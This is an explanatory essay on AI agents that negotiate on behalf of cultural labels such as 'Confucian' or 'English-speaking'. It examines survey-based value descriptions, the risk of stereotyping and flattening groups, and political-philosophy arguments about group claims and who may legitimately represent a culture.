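# Whose values an AI should negotiate for when it represents a culture, and the risk of stereotyping by cultural label

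## What it means for an AI to negotiate for a culture

An AI agent is a program, now usually running on a large language model, that carries out tasks for someone. The person or group it acts for, and should answer to, is its principal. Most agents have a principal who is easy to identify, such as a customer or a firm, but researchers have recently begun to build agents that speak for a whole culture. They give each agent a cultural label, such as "Confucian" or "English-speaking", and a description of what people under that label value, then have the agents work out a common position on a disputed question. The aim is to let more than one set of values shape what AI systems do. But a culture cannot instruct, correct or dismiss its agent, so someone else has to decide which values the agent will represent.

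*A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a model example of a clash between East Asian and Western cultures: whether the law should require adult children to support their elderly parents. If a "Confucian" agent and an "English-speaking" agent had to settle this question, the first would probably begin in favour, citing filial duty, and the second against, citing personal freedom. They might agree on a duty that applies only to destitute parents, is capped according to the child's income, and lapses if the parent once abandoned the child. This compromise looks sensible, but whether it deserves any authority with the people under either label depends on decisions the designers made before the negotiation began.

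### Three choices in the set-up

The designers decided who the parties are, how to describe each party's values, and what rule turns two positions into one agreement. Baum (2020) draws nearly the same distinctions for AI systems that follow the combined moral views of a society, which he calls standing (whose views to include), measurement (how to identify those views) and aggregation (how to combine them). He argues that designers cannot avoid these choices, because a society has no single combined view for them to find. A negotiation combines views by bargaining instead of by voting or averaging. Designers can get any one of the three choices wrong even when the other two are sound.

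Even if the agents describe each culture accurately and follow a fair procedure, giving each culture one representative leaves no place for conflicts within it. In both cultures, a parental support law would affect parents without pensions, children with and without money, and whichever sibling already does the caring. The agents could reach an agreement that is balanced between the cultures but doesn't address the conflict between generations or siblings. Each agent may also represent a narrower group than its label suggests. Zhang and colleagues use China alone to represent the Confucian countries and the United States alone to represent the English-speaking ones, so a Japanese or New Zealand view counts only where it matches the Chinese or American one.

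Even when the parties are the right ones, a value description, the text that tells an agent what its party values, can settle the outcome before the negotiation starts. The sample description that Zhang and colleagues print for their English-speaking agent is a page of short lists covering core values, accepted and rejected behaviour, and views on common issues. It doesn't mention parents, but one line instructs the agent to "prefer voluntary cooperation over mandated solutions", and an agent that takes this seriously can hardly agree to any statutory duty. Yet people in English-speaking countries live with many mandated solutions to old age, including compulsory pension contributions.

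The wording of the question matters as much as the wording of the values. The worked example starts with whether children should financially support their parents, but the rewritten debate topic is whether the law should require them to. Many people would answer yes to the first and no to the second, so an accurate description of their sense of duty would misstate their view of the law.

The negotiation rule can favour one side even when the parties and descriptions are right. If failed talks mean no law, the agent that opposes the law loses nothing by refusing, and any compromise will tend to be close to its position. If failed talks mean that a strict law takes effect, the other side has the advantage, although nobody's values have changed. The underlying language model can also skew the result, in a way that is harder to see. Zhang and colleagues compared their bargaining method with a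 plain debate, in which agents argue until each endorses the other's position, and the debate's outcomes drifted towards the American pole. Designers may not notice that they have picked a rule, because methods for aligning AI with human values often combine people's views implicitly or indirectly, as Baum and Slavkovik point out in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*.

### Where the labels come from

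In this research, labels such as "Confucian" and "English-speaking" usually refer to regions on the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map, rather than to a philosophy or a language. The map is based on the World Values Survey (WVS), which the political scientist Ronald Inglehart started in 1981. In waves a few years apart, national teams interview representative samples face to face, asking about 250 questions, according to the Institute for Futures Studies' *World Values Survey*. The Policy Institute at King's, in *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*, counts over 450,000 respondents in 120 countries. An eighth wave began in January 2024 and is scheduled to run until 2026, according to the Center for Political Studies' *WVS World Values Survey*. Recent AI studies mostly use the seventh wave, from 2017 to 2022.

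Inglehart and his colleague Christian Welzel placed countries on a vertical axis from traditional to secular-rational values and a horizontal axis from survival to self-expression values. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes the first axis as the importance of religious doctrine in a society. It describes the second as people's autonomy from kinship obligations when they plan their lives, which closely fits the elderly-parents case.

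The questions behind the axis are less obliging. A country's place on the map depends on ten indicators, which *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) lists:

- happiness
- trust in other people
- respect for authority
- having signed a petition
- the importance of God
- whether homosexuality is justifiable
- whether abortion is justifiable
- national pride
- an index of post-materialism, roughly the priority of self-expression over economic and physical security
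- an index of autonomy

None of the ten questions is about what children owe their parents. Factor analysis, a statistical method for condensing many correlated answers into a few scores, reduces each respondent's ten answers to two scores. The weighted average of those scores across a country's respondents gives the country's point on the map. An agent that knows only this point knows an average on other subjects, so anything it says about supporting parents is an inference.

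The clusters are groups of neighbouring countries on the map with a line drawn around them. *The Inglehart-Welzel World Cultural Map (2020)*, issued by the World Values Survey in a preliminary version, has eight: Confucian, English-speaking, Protestant Europe, Catholic Europe, Orthodox Europe, Latin America, African-Islamic, and West and South Asia. The names mix religion, language and geography. The Confucian cluster consists of China, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macao, and the English-speaking cluster includes the United States, Great Britain, Australia and New Zealand. A February 2023 edition covers 111 countries and societies, according to Leuphana University Lüneburg's *New World Values Survey* (2023).

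The Institute for Futures Studies warns that the maps are "manually drawn and therefore approximate", and critics have accused them of essentialism, the belief that a culture has a fixed core which all its members share. A different summary of the same survey can also group countries differently. On an individualism index from the seventh wave, published by the institute, Japan scores 60 out of 100, closer to the United States at 62 than to South Korea at 48. The World Values Survey reports that countries' positions relative to one another are very stable, but that countries generally move towards the secular and self-expressive corner as their populations grow richer and better educated, so a description of a country's values applies to a particular time.

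Researchers in this area often use two other instruments. One is Geert Hofstede's set of six dimensions, which he arrived at by comparing national samples: power distance (how far people accept unequal power), individualism versus collectivism, masculinity versus femininity (achievement and assertiveness versus care and quality of life), uncertainty avoidance, long-term versus short-term orientation, and indulgence versus restraint. Each country gets a score on each dimension, nominally from 0 to 100. The questions are narrower than the dimension names suggest. Zhang and colleagues reproduce the scoring formulas, and the one for individualism uses four answers about how much the respondent, in an ideal job, would value job security, time for home life, interesting work, and having a job that family and friends respect. Those answers are a weak basis for deriving a position on parental maintenance.

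The psychologist Shalom Schwartz began with the values of individuals. His theory has ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. They form a circle in which neighbours are compatible and opposites conflict. The two main conflicts are between openness to change and conservation, and between self-enhancement and self-transcendence. *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012), which draws on findings from 82 countries, reports large differences between individuals but a similar average ranking of the ten values in most societies. Schwartz (2022) adds that people everywhere feel both of the main conflicts themselves. This fits poorly with the two-agent design. A single person in Seoul or Sydney may feel torn between looking after a parent and living their own life, but the design assigns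 one side of that conflict to each culture.

### Flattening, stereotyping and caricature

A short description can misrepresent a group in several ways, which need different corrections. Flattening means representing a group with less internal variety than it has. Stereotyping means reducing the group to a fixed set of traits and attributing them to its members. In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) treat stereotyping as a special case of flattening in which only a stock set of descriptors remains. Caricature means exaggerating the traits that set a group apart.

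In an invented example, 100 people in each of two groups rate their agreement that the law should oblige adult children to support their parents, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The first two rows show their true answers, and the other three show possible misdescriptions of group A.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, true answers | 20 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 3.5 | 1.6 |
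| Group B, true answers | 35 | 15 | 10 | 15 | 25 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| A, flattened | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| A, stereotyped | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| A, caricatured | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 70 | 4.4 | 1.1 |

The flattened row has the right average, so it would pass a test that compares averages, but it omits the 30 people in group A who oppose the law and the 40 who strongly want it. An agent working from that row would expect its side to accept almost any mild compromise, when one person in five would resent having a law at all. The stereotyped row attributes the majority's leaning to every member. The caricatured row keeps some dissenters but more than doubles the distance between the groups, from 0.7 to 1.6 points, so negotiators would overestimate their disagreement. In the true answers, the groups overlap heavily. If one person is drawn at random from each group, the member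 of group B is keener on the law more than a quarter of the time.

Language models make the flattening error in practice. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer WVS questions as a typical person from a given country and got answers far more concentrated than those of real respondents. Their correction widens the spread of the answers without changing the average. If a model gives answer *k*, with numerical value *r<sub>k</sub>*, the probability *p<sub>k</sub>*, they replace it with a new probability proportional to *p<sub>k</sub>*<sup>1/*T*</sup> · exp(*βr<sub>k</sub>*). Raising *T* spreads the answers out, and they choose *β* to keep the average the same. Setting *T* requires real survey data, so an agent that has only a cultural label cannot use this correction.

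### Why developers want such agents

The case for building cultural agents starts with the Western lean in models' default answers. In the best-known test, which *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises, Tao and colleagues (2024) put the map's ten questions to five OpenAI models, whose answers most resembled those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling the later models which country to answer for brought their answers closer to the local survey results in 71 to 81 per cent of countries, but did not remove the Western lean.

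Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the exercise with twelve models, including Chinese ones. Two refused too many questions to be placed on the map, and the other ten all landed in its self-expressive half. The lean toward self-expression therefore looks reliable, but a model's exact coordinates do not, because changing only the tone of the prompt moved one model by 2.4 map units, about the distance between some real countries.

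In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave three leading models ten personal dilemmas, including one about filial duty, from users in ten countries. On a scale from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist), the advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than World Values Survey answers from the same countries, and 1.85 points more in Nigeria. These gaps are rough estimates because each dilemma was compared with a single survey item. The dilemma about an eldest child living abroad, for example, was compared with an item about obedience. For Japan, the models' advice was more collectivist than the survey answers, which looks like the effect of an old stereotype.

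So a developer who wants the elderly-parents question considered from more than one side has good reason not to rely on a model's default voice. Adding a cultural label is the easiest alternative, but it is unreliable. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested four models on 101 World Values Survey questions and found that naming a country often changed the answers considerably, though not always towards what people in that country had said. Three of the four models came closer to the survey when asked to forecast how someone from the country would answer than when asked to answer as that person, and a cultural negotiator has to speak as that person.

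## Arguments over whether a culture can be a party to a negotiation

Even a perfectly accurate cultural agent would face the objection that a culture may not be the kind of thing that can have claims. Political philosophers argued over this in the 1980s and 1990s, when Canadian provinces, indigenous nations and immigrant communities were making such claims. They wanted to know what a state owes people who ask for something in the name of their culture. Their answers also limit what an agent could reasonably demand on a culture's behalf.

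### Recognition and the context of choice

In *The Politics of Recognition*, the philosopher Charles Taylor argues that people form their identities in conversation with others, first with their parents and later with the wider society, and never become fully independent of how those others see them. If a society portrays some of its members as inferior, they may come to believe it, and Taylor counts this as a real injury. Since people draw much of their identity from a shared culture, contempt for the culture can injure them too.

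One modest demand that follows is that other people not describe the group in a false or belittling way. A cultural agent could make that demand of the other agents, but it also applies to the agent itself. If the agent repeats a list of stock traits to the other parties in the group's name, it presents the kind of reduced picture that worries Taylor.

A stronger demand is for a culture's survival. Taylor's example is Quebec, whose government at the time barred French-speaking and immigrant families from sending their children to English-language schools, required firms with more than fifty employees to operate in French, and banned commercial signs in other languages. Taylor thinks these laws are meant to ensure that there will be people in future who want to speak French, and not just to preserve the language for anyone who wants it, as a government might preserve clean air. In his view,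 a liberal society may pursue such a collective goal, and may vary some of its rules to do so, provided that it protects everyone's fundamental liberties and respects those who don't share the goal. He counts life, liberty, due process, free speech and free practice of religion as fundamental, but not the choice of language on shop signs.

Taylor is more cautious about a culture's worth. He argues that if a culture has shaped whole societies for a long time, outsiders should presume it has something important to offer everyone, then test that presumption by studying it. But nobody can have a right to a favourable verdict, because the verdict depends on what the study finds. An agent that relied on Taylor's argument could insist that its counterparts take filial duty seriously, but not that they accept it.

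Will Kymlicka derives minority rights from individual freedom in *Liberalism, Community and Culture* (1989) and *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995). He argues that freedom means choosing among options. People get their options, and their sense of what the options are worth, from a "societal culture": a way of life, usually with a shared language and history, that covers education, religion, work, leisure and family. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of his view, people find it very hard to exchange their own culture for another, and their self-respect depends on others' respect for their culture. Members of a minority can lose their culture through other people's decisions, so they may claim special protections to put them on an equal footing with the majority, whose culture is already secure because schools, courts and offices use its language.

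The two philosophers disagree about what such protections are for. Kymlicka separates the existence of a culture from its character at a given moment. Quebec, for instance, remained a distinct society after most of its people stopped going to church. Members may therefore change their traditions without weakening their claim to protection, and nobody can invoke the claim to stop them. Taylor objects that this argument helps only people alive now and doesn't justify measures to keep a culture going through indefinite future generations. He thinks French Canadians and indigenous peoples want that lasting survival.

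In the elderly-parents case, Taylor's argument would allow an agent to ask for a maintenance law if the law served a collective goal that the society had actually adopted, since a duty to spend part of one's income on a parent breaches none of the liberties he names. The agent would also have to offer safeguards to people who reject the goal. Kymlicka's argument offers much less support to a "Confucian" or "English-speaking" agent. Neither label refers to a societal culture in his sense, because the first covers several languages and the second several national histories. Most people under either label also belong to the majority in their own country, so they lack the disadvantage that would justify special protection. His argument fits Korean speakers in north-east China or Māori in New Zealand much better, but the cluster labels group them with the majorities.

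### Who decides what belongs to a culture

Either argument requires a negotiator to know where a culture ends and what belongs to it. In *The Claims of Culture*, Seyla Benhabib (2018; first published 2002) denies that cultures are clearly defined wholes, because people are always in conflict over their boundaries. She holds that members know their culture through stories and arguments about what their practices mean, and that they tell these stories differently. The impression of a single coherent whole comes mainly from observers who want to describe or govern the group. Anyone who writes a value description therefore takes a side in the members' argument, even if they only mean to report it.

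Uma Narayan (2004), in *Undoing the 'package picture' of cultures*, explains how one side's version of a culture comes to be accepted as its essence. She uses "package picture" for the idea that cultures are like sealed parcels, each with distinctive contents. She points out that people invented the labels for cultures at particular times and for political purposes. The ancient Greeks did not think of themselves as part of western culture, English speakers began to call Europe "western" around 1600, and the label "Indian culture" is connected to Britain's unification of many territories under one rule.

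The values attributed to cultures have a similar history. Europeans presented liberty and equality as Western values while their governments practised slavery and denied both to many of their own subjects. The British described Indians as spiritual and treated this as evidence that they were not ready to govern themselves. Many Indian nationalists accepted the description but argued that it made their culture distinct from the West's and superior to it. Both groups came to accept a contrast between India and the West that described neither society well.

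Narayan describes a comparable process within groups, which she calls selective labelling. People with power describe the changes they like as compatible with tradition and the changes they dislike as betrayals of it. She cites research by Olayinka Koso-Thomas, which found that people in Sierra Leone had given up almost all the initiation rites and training that used to precede female circumcision because they no longer had the time or money, yet still saw the cutting itself as crucial to preserving tradition.

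Suppose custom once gave the eldest son the family house and, in return, made his household responsible for his parents. The children now divide the inheritance equally, but everyone still expects the eldest son's wife to provide the care, and they call this filial duty. An AI agent with "filial duty" in its value description would defend that expectation without knowing that the household used to receive the house in return.

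People with good intentions can also make this mistake. In an earlier essay, *Essence of Culture and a Sense of History* (1998), Narayan argues that some forms of cultural relativism accept the same essentialist notions as the colonial attitudes they reject. Developers of cultural agents run a similar risk when they use cultural labels to avoid imposing Western values. In *Beyond Preference Aggregation*, Zhang and Lu (2026) similarly criticize alignment research that treats "Western societies" or "Indigenous communities" as stable units of preference.

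The economist Amartya Sen, in *Identity and Violence* (2006), objects to sorting people by culture. He argues that everyone belongs to many groups at once, by citizenship, religion, language, profession, class, sex and politics, and has to decide how much each one matters in each situation. A nurse in Seoul who looks after other people's parents might think about a maintenance law as a nurse, a taxpayer, an only child or a Christian before she thought about it as a Confucian. An agent that represents her only as a Confucian has decided for her which identity matters. Sen uses the term "plural monoculturalism" for an arrangement in which cultures exist side by side without mixing, and a negotiation between agents that each represent a single culture looks much like that arrangement.

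The political theorist Anne Phillips would keep many multicultural policies but stop treating cultures as entities with claims. In *Multiculturalism without Culture* (2007), she grounds these policies in the rights of individuals and the unequal treatment they suffer. She also objects to explaining what minorities do by their culture while assuming that everyone else acts for reasons. On this approach, a woman who wants time off work to look after her father has a claim as a carer, and nobody has to decide whether caring for him is part of her culture.

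### Costs to internal minorities

Disagreement within a group matters more because its members often don't share the benefits and burdens of what it wins. An internal minority consists of members who dissent from the group's dominant norms or are disadvantaged by them, and it may be a numerical majority. Kymlicka tries to protect such members by distinguishing two kinds of group claim. External protections limit what the larger society can do to the group, for example by preventing outsiders from buying up its land. Internal restrictions limit what members can do, for example by punishing those who question the group's religion. He defends external protections and, with some exceptions, rejects internal restrictions, because he wants to secure a culture so that its members can choose how to live.

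Other theorists require less of a community. According to Bhikhu Parekh's *Varied Moral World*, Michael Oakeshott and John Gray require little more than basic civility, and Chandran Kukathas also requires that dissenters be free to leave. Under Kymlicka's stricter test, a law that makes adult children support their parents is an internal restriction if a group seeks it for its own members. A rule that lets immigrant families bring a grandmother into the country, or build an extra room for her, is closer to an external protection, because the wider society has to accommodate the group.

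Susan Moller Okin (1998), in *Feminism and Multiculturalism*, shares many of Kymlicka's commitments but thinks his test misses most of the problem, because it detects open discrimination in laws and public offices while groups exercise much of their control at home. Religious and cultural minorities often care most about governing marriage, divorce, custody, family property and inheritance, so a defence of "cultural practices" tends to affect women and girls much more than men and boys. A group may let women vote and hold office and still leave them most of the unpaid work of the family. Okin argues that virtually no culture, majority or minority, would satisfy Kymlicka's ban on sex discrimination if it applied inside the household. A woman's place within her culture matters at least as much to her self-respect and capacity to choose as the culture's security does.

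One of Okin's examples is Israel's Ultra-Orthodox community. Avishai Margalit and Moshe Halbertal defend generous state support for it, including heavily subsidised schools, because they think members need their own culture to preserve their identity. But the boys' schools teach almost no secular subjects, because the community considers religious study the highest calling, and the girls' schools prepare them to support men who study. The subsidy the community has won therefore leaves a boy with a gift for music, or a girl who wants to be a religious scholar, worse off.

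The pattern can be less formal. Okin also draws on Laurie Olsen's study of immigrant students at a California high school. Boys there tended to feel they could choose between their parents' culture and the American one, while girls felt they had to navigate between the two. Some girls did not know whether their parents would arrange a marriage for them, need their help with younger siblings, or send them back to their home country to help relatives.

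A concession on care for elderly parents could divide a family in the same way. Suppose the "Confucian" agent wins a clause that lets children meet their duty by providing care in person instead of paying for it, because its value description favours family care. In a hypothetical family, a destitute mother needs 20 hours of help a week, which would cost the state £300 at £15 an hour. Her son keeps his full-time job, while her daughter, who earns £15 an hour, gives up 20 hours of paid work to look after her. The mother gets her care, the son pays nothing and the state saves £300 a week, but the daughter loses £300 a week before tax, plus the pension contributions on it. An agent that keeps a single score for its whole culture would still count the clause as a success.

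Janet Halley, in *Culture Constrains*, doubts that external protections can be separated from internal restrictions as neatly as Kymlicka's argument requires. Kymlicka treats an indigenous nation's common ownership of land as an external protection because it stops outsiders from buying the group out. It also makes borrowing harder for members, which he calls a by-product. Halley replies that common ownership typically leaves most members with no property they can sell. A poor member therefore can't sell or lease land in order to move away, and the rule holds the group together partly by keeping her there, whatever its makers intended.

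Halley makes the same point about membership rules. Santa Clara Pueblo, an indigenous nation in the United States, admitted the children of men who married outsiders but not the children of women who did, which gave young women a strong incentive to marry inside the group. Halley also thinks Okin's focus on women is too narrow, because adults hold power over children as well, and policies for cultural survival usually work through children. The intentions behind a concession on elderly parents are therefore a poor guide to its effects. If the state paid families to keep a parent at home, outsiders would bear the cost and nobody would have to accept the money, but a low-paid daughter would still have one more reason to stay home.

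Okin's argument can also lead to stereotyping. Leti Volpp, in *Feminism versus Multiculturalism*, objects that people who set feminism against multiculturalism assume that minority women are victims of their cultures. She argues that they overlook the other forces that affect these women's lives and how the women act for themselves under patriarchy. In the invented family, the low wage, the price of care and the division of paid work may have kept the daughter at home as much as filial duty did. A designer who replaced "Confucians value filial duty" with "Confucian women suffer from filial duty" would still be relying on a stereotype.

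Okin proposes that women, especially young women, be fully represented in negotiations about group rights, since older women may have come to support the existing order. Homi Bhabha, in *Liberalism's Sacred Cow*, says this smacks "just a little" of divide and rule. He adds that liberal values are less foreign to post-colonial peoples, and less simply a matter of generation, than she suggests. In *Susan Okin Responds*, Okin answers that she wants negotiators to hear dissent that already exists within the group. She doesn't expect young women to agree with her or with one another. In the French dispute over headscarves, some saw the scarf as a positive statement of identity and others as something their families or leaders had imposed. She advises holding independent discussions with the women of any group whose spokesmen claim rights for it, which is good advice whatever the women say.

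### Collective goods and strategic labels

If negotiators dealt only with individuals, they would avoid many of these problems, but they would also miss goods that people can have only together, such as a shared language. Speakers of a minority language may each have good reasons to use the majority's language at work, in shops and with friends, but together their choices can end a language that nearly all of them wanted to keep. A survey of what each person does or wants for themselves could easily miss this. Some rituals also depend on other people. Many families in China, Taiwan and Hong Kong visit ancestral graves at the Qingming festival in spring, a public holiday there. An individual right to a day's leave would be a poor substitute, because relatives need the same day off.

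Financial support for parents is a weaker example. A son can send his mother money whether or not his neighbours send any to theirs. Other people's conduct still matters somewhat, because employers and pension systems adapt to what most families do, and a custom is harder to keep up when few people follow it. This gives a group a reason to ask for conditions in which willing families can support one another, but compelling unwilling families would need a much stronger justification.

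Even if a culture is a real collective good, that does not settle who has to maintain it. Halley quotes Kwame Anthony Appiah, who doubts that a policy of cultural survival can respect the autonomy of future individuals. Planning for a culture to survive through people not yet born also means planning to raise them to be attached to it.

In *Equal Recognition*, Alan Patten (2015) offers a way to accept collective claims without guaranteeing that any culture will survive. In his view, the state owes people a fair opportunity to pursue the commitments they actually have, and should accommodate those commitments equally. A state that provides services in the majority's language may therefore have to provide comparable services in a minority's language. But it need not guarantee that the minority's language survives if speakers who have that opportunity give it up.

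Patten also defines a culture without giving it an essence. In his account, a culture continues as long as one generation of its members controls the upbringing of the next, however much their beliefs change. This answers Narayan's objection to treating a culture's contents as fixed, but it makes a culture's existence depend on control over children, which is what worries Halley.

Defenders of group claims can also admit that a label is partly a fiction and use it anyway, which the literary theorist Gayatri Spivak called strategic essentialism. When a government treats people alike because of a label, they may need the same label to resist. Narayan's history partly supports this. The name "Indian" came out of colonial rule, and nationalists also used it to challenge that rule together. But the nationalists who embraced Indian "spirituality" accepted a description as well as a name, and Narayan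 argues that they helped perpetuate an essentialist idea of their own culture.

A label can identify people in a shared situation, such as everyone British India governed, without implying that they share values. Cultural agents instead use labels to generate values. Using a label strategically also requires people who chose the strategy and can abandon it when it stops helping them, whereas a designer chooses a cultural agent's label.

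### Conditions for a group claim

These objections still allow a group claim, but only a narrower one than a cultural label suggests. The claim should concern something members can have or keep only together, because individual rights of the kind Phillips defends can cover much of the rest. It should define the group by a shared situation, so that members can disagree about values and still belong. Benhabib accepts special arrangements for groups only if their members keep equal rights, decide for themselves whether they belong, and are free to leave.

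The burdens should fall on people outside the group or on members who have accepted them. Negotiators have to examine likely effects as well as intentions, as Halley's example of common land shows. They also have to hear separately from those who stand to lose, as Okin proposes. These requirements give quite different results for four demands that an agent might make in the elderly-parents case.

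| Demand | Do members need each other to have it? | Who bears the cost | Strength as a group claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public holiday for visiting family graves | Yes, relatives need the same day | Employers and the public | Strong |
| Care homes that use a minority's language | Largely, since a home needs enough residents who speak it | Taxpayers | Strong for a minority, unnecessary for a majority |
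| Payments to people who look after a parent at home | No, each carer could claim individually | Taxpayers, and whoever gives up paid work | Weak, though carers may have a good claim of their own |
| A legal duty on all adult children to support their parents | Mostly not | Adult children, including those who object | Weak |

The compromise from the original example, a capped duty towards destitute parents, is milder than an unconditional duty but, as a group claim, has the same basic weakness. Its limits protect children who are poor or whose parents deserted them, but not the daughter who already provides the care. A legislature could still defend such a law by pointing to parents who have nothing to live on, but that argument rests on need and applies as much to a destitute parent in Sydney as to one in Seoul.

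## Arguments over who may speak for a culture

Even if a group has a sound claim, such as one for a shared day off to visit family graves, somebody has to make it and decide what to accept in exchange for dropping it. A union negotiator can do that because the members chose her and can replace her. Nobody has ever chosen a negotiator for everyone labelled "Confucian", so a developer has to pick a principal for the agent or leave those decisions to the language model.

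### Six candidate principals

Canonical texts are the easiest source of instructions to find for an agent that represents a tradition. A "Confucian" agent that followed the classics would give great weight to filial duty, but it would have to decide for itself whether that duty should be legally enforceable. An "English-speaking" agent would have no agreed canon, so its designer would have to choose one. Both agents would leave out living people who disagree with the texts or have never read them, and nobody could change the agents' instructions, though scholars could correct misreadings.

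The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* describes a proposal by John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer. They think that bodies such as the World Trade Organization represent discourses (roughly, shared sets of concepts and assumptions) because these bodies affect too many people to include everyone. On this view, an agent could properly contribute Confucian arguments to a debate. It would have no standing to make concessions, because people would bear the resulting losses.

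A government, unlike a text, can give instructions, read the draft agreement and recall the agent. An agent for the state would probably defend the existing law on parental support, or whatever reform ministers wanted. It would leave out the views of the opposition and many emigrants. Neither cultural label corresponds to a single government. Citizens could correct the agent only by changing the government, which is harder in some countries than in others. Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, describe regimes that hold regular elections without massive fraud while incumbents harass the opposition and keep it out of the media. Religious and community leaders often lack even that much of a mandate. Okin's advice to consult a group's women separately from its spokesmen applies to these leaders.

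A developer with survey data could have the agent follow the current majority. In the invented group A from the first section, 60 people out of 100 agreed that the law should oblige adult children to support their parents, so the agent would back the law. It would not represent the 30 opponents or the 10 people in the middle. If the majority changed, a later survey could correct the agent, but only on questions the pollsters chose to ask. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) describes ordinary polls as collecting the opinions people already have, on a fixed set of options, without asking anyone to examine or justify them. Some of the 60 may never have considered what happens when one sibling pays and another refuses.

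If the agent had the full distribution of answers, it would know about the 30 opponents but not what to do about them. It could argue for the median member's position of 4 out of 5, or mild support. It could also put the 20 strong opponents first and ask for a right to opt out, although the law would then hardly impose a duty. This is Baum's aggregation problem within a single party. The agent would still leave out anyone the survey missed, and children, who would live under the law longest. People who answer surveys rarely learn how their answers are used, so they could do little to correct the agent.

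People might also change their minds after hearing from carers, elderly parents and economists. James Fishkin's deliberative polls are designed to measure this. Organisers poll a representative sample, give the participants information, have them discuss the question in small groups, and poll them again. The second result estimates what the public would think if it had a better chance to consider the question. An agent that followed the second result might give up the legal duty in favour of publicly funded care if the discussion had moved participants that way. People who did not take part could reasonably refuse to be bound by other people's change of mind. Organisers could invite the participants back to correct the agent, but a discussion simulated by a language model would have no participants to invite.

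Finally, the principal could be a list of named people who have agreed to let the agent act for them. Twelve people in Seoul could ask for a duty capped at a tenth of a child's income, read the draft agreement and reject it. They could correct the agent easily, but the agent would leave out everyone else and could not honestly call itself Confucian, though others might still treat it as Confucian. Townsend and Lupin discuss people whom others treat as a group's spokesperson even though neither they nor the group accept the role, and even after they disavow it. Salkin (2021), in *The Conscription of Informal Political Representatives*, adds that this can happen without the person's knowledge. Before consenting, the twelve would therefore need to know how others were likely to use their words.

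Only the government and the named individuals can reliably instruct an agent and dismiss it, and neither of them is a culture.

### What a labelled agent can and cannot be

Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967) is still the usual starting point for asking what makes someone a representative. Pitkin distinguishes several forms of representation, each with its own test. The last column applies these tests to an agent that has only a cultural label.

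| Form | Test | Agent with only a cultural label |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | How did the representative get the position? | A developer assigned it |
| Accountability | Can the represented punish the representative or get a response? | No |
| Descriptive | Does the representative resemble them or share their experience? | At most, its answers resemble theirs |
| Symbolic | Do they accept the representative as standing for them? | Unknown until someone asks them |
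| Substantive | Does the representative act in their interest and respond to them? | Perhaps in their interest, by luck, but without responding to them |

Authorisation and accountability show whether someone holds a position properly, but not whether they do the job well. Pitkin thinks many disputes about representatives arise because people judge one form of representation by the test for another. Developers of cultural agents can easily make this mistake, because they often check whether an agent's answers match a survey. That tests resemblance, and a good score is no evidence that the agent has authority to speak for the culture. Pitkin similarly complained that descriptive representation leaves "no room for representation as accountability".

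The resemblance is also weak. Anne Phillips gives four arguments for having members of disadvantaged groups in legislatures: they serve as role models, help compensate for past injustice, raise interests that others overlook, and encourage people to take part in politics. An AI agent could help with overlooked interests, but the other three arguments depend on the representative belonging to the group, which the agent does not.

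A cultural agent that explains itself only to its developer and the other agents has not accounted to the people under its label, even though its ability to give reasons on request may make accountability look more achievable. Jane Mansbridge separates accountability as punishment from accountability as explaining what one did and why. She argues that punishment matters less when people have picked a representative who already wants what they want. This requires the people themselves to choose the representative. She also describes a fuller version of account-giving, in which both sides ask questions and check whether they still agree.

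Under Andrew Rehfeld's much easier test, a person is a representative if the relevant audience accepts them as one. Salkin (2021), in *Democracy within, justice without*, applies a similar idea to people who speak for a group without being elected. In 1895 Rufus Bullock, a former governor of Georgia, introduced the Black educator Booker T. Washington to a mixed audience in Atlanta as a representative of Black Americans, and two presidents later asked him for advice on race relations. In Salkin's view, audiences like these made Washington a representative, whatever he intended.

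Designers do the same for a cultural agent when they record its acceptance of a deal as the culture's acceptance. This explains how an agent without authority can gain influence, but it doesn't justify that influence.

### Delegates, trustees and the power to concede

Political theorists have long disagreed about how closely representatives should follow instructions. A delegate follows the principal's stated views, while a trustee uses its own judgment of the principal's interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates the delegate model most strongly with James Madison. Edmund Burke gave the best-known defence of the trustee model in a speech to the voters of Bristol in 1774. He agreed that he should give their wishes great weight and always put their interests before his own. But he said that a representative owes voters "not his industry only, but his judgment", and betrays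 them if he sacrifices that judgment to their opinion.

Burke's argument depends on his view of Parliament as an assembly of one nation deliberating about its common good, not "a congress of ambassadors from different and hostile interests", as he puts it in the extract published by the University of Chicago Press. Members could use their own judgment because they were all supposed to be working on the same question. Agents that bargain for separate cultures are much closer to the congress of ambassadors, so his defence of independent judgment doesn't easily apply to them. Bristol's voters could also vote Burke out if they disliked his judgment, and he gave up the seat in 1780 when he was heading for defeat.

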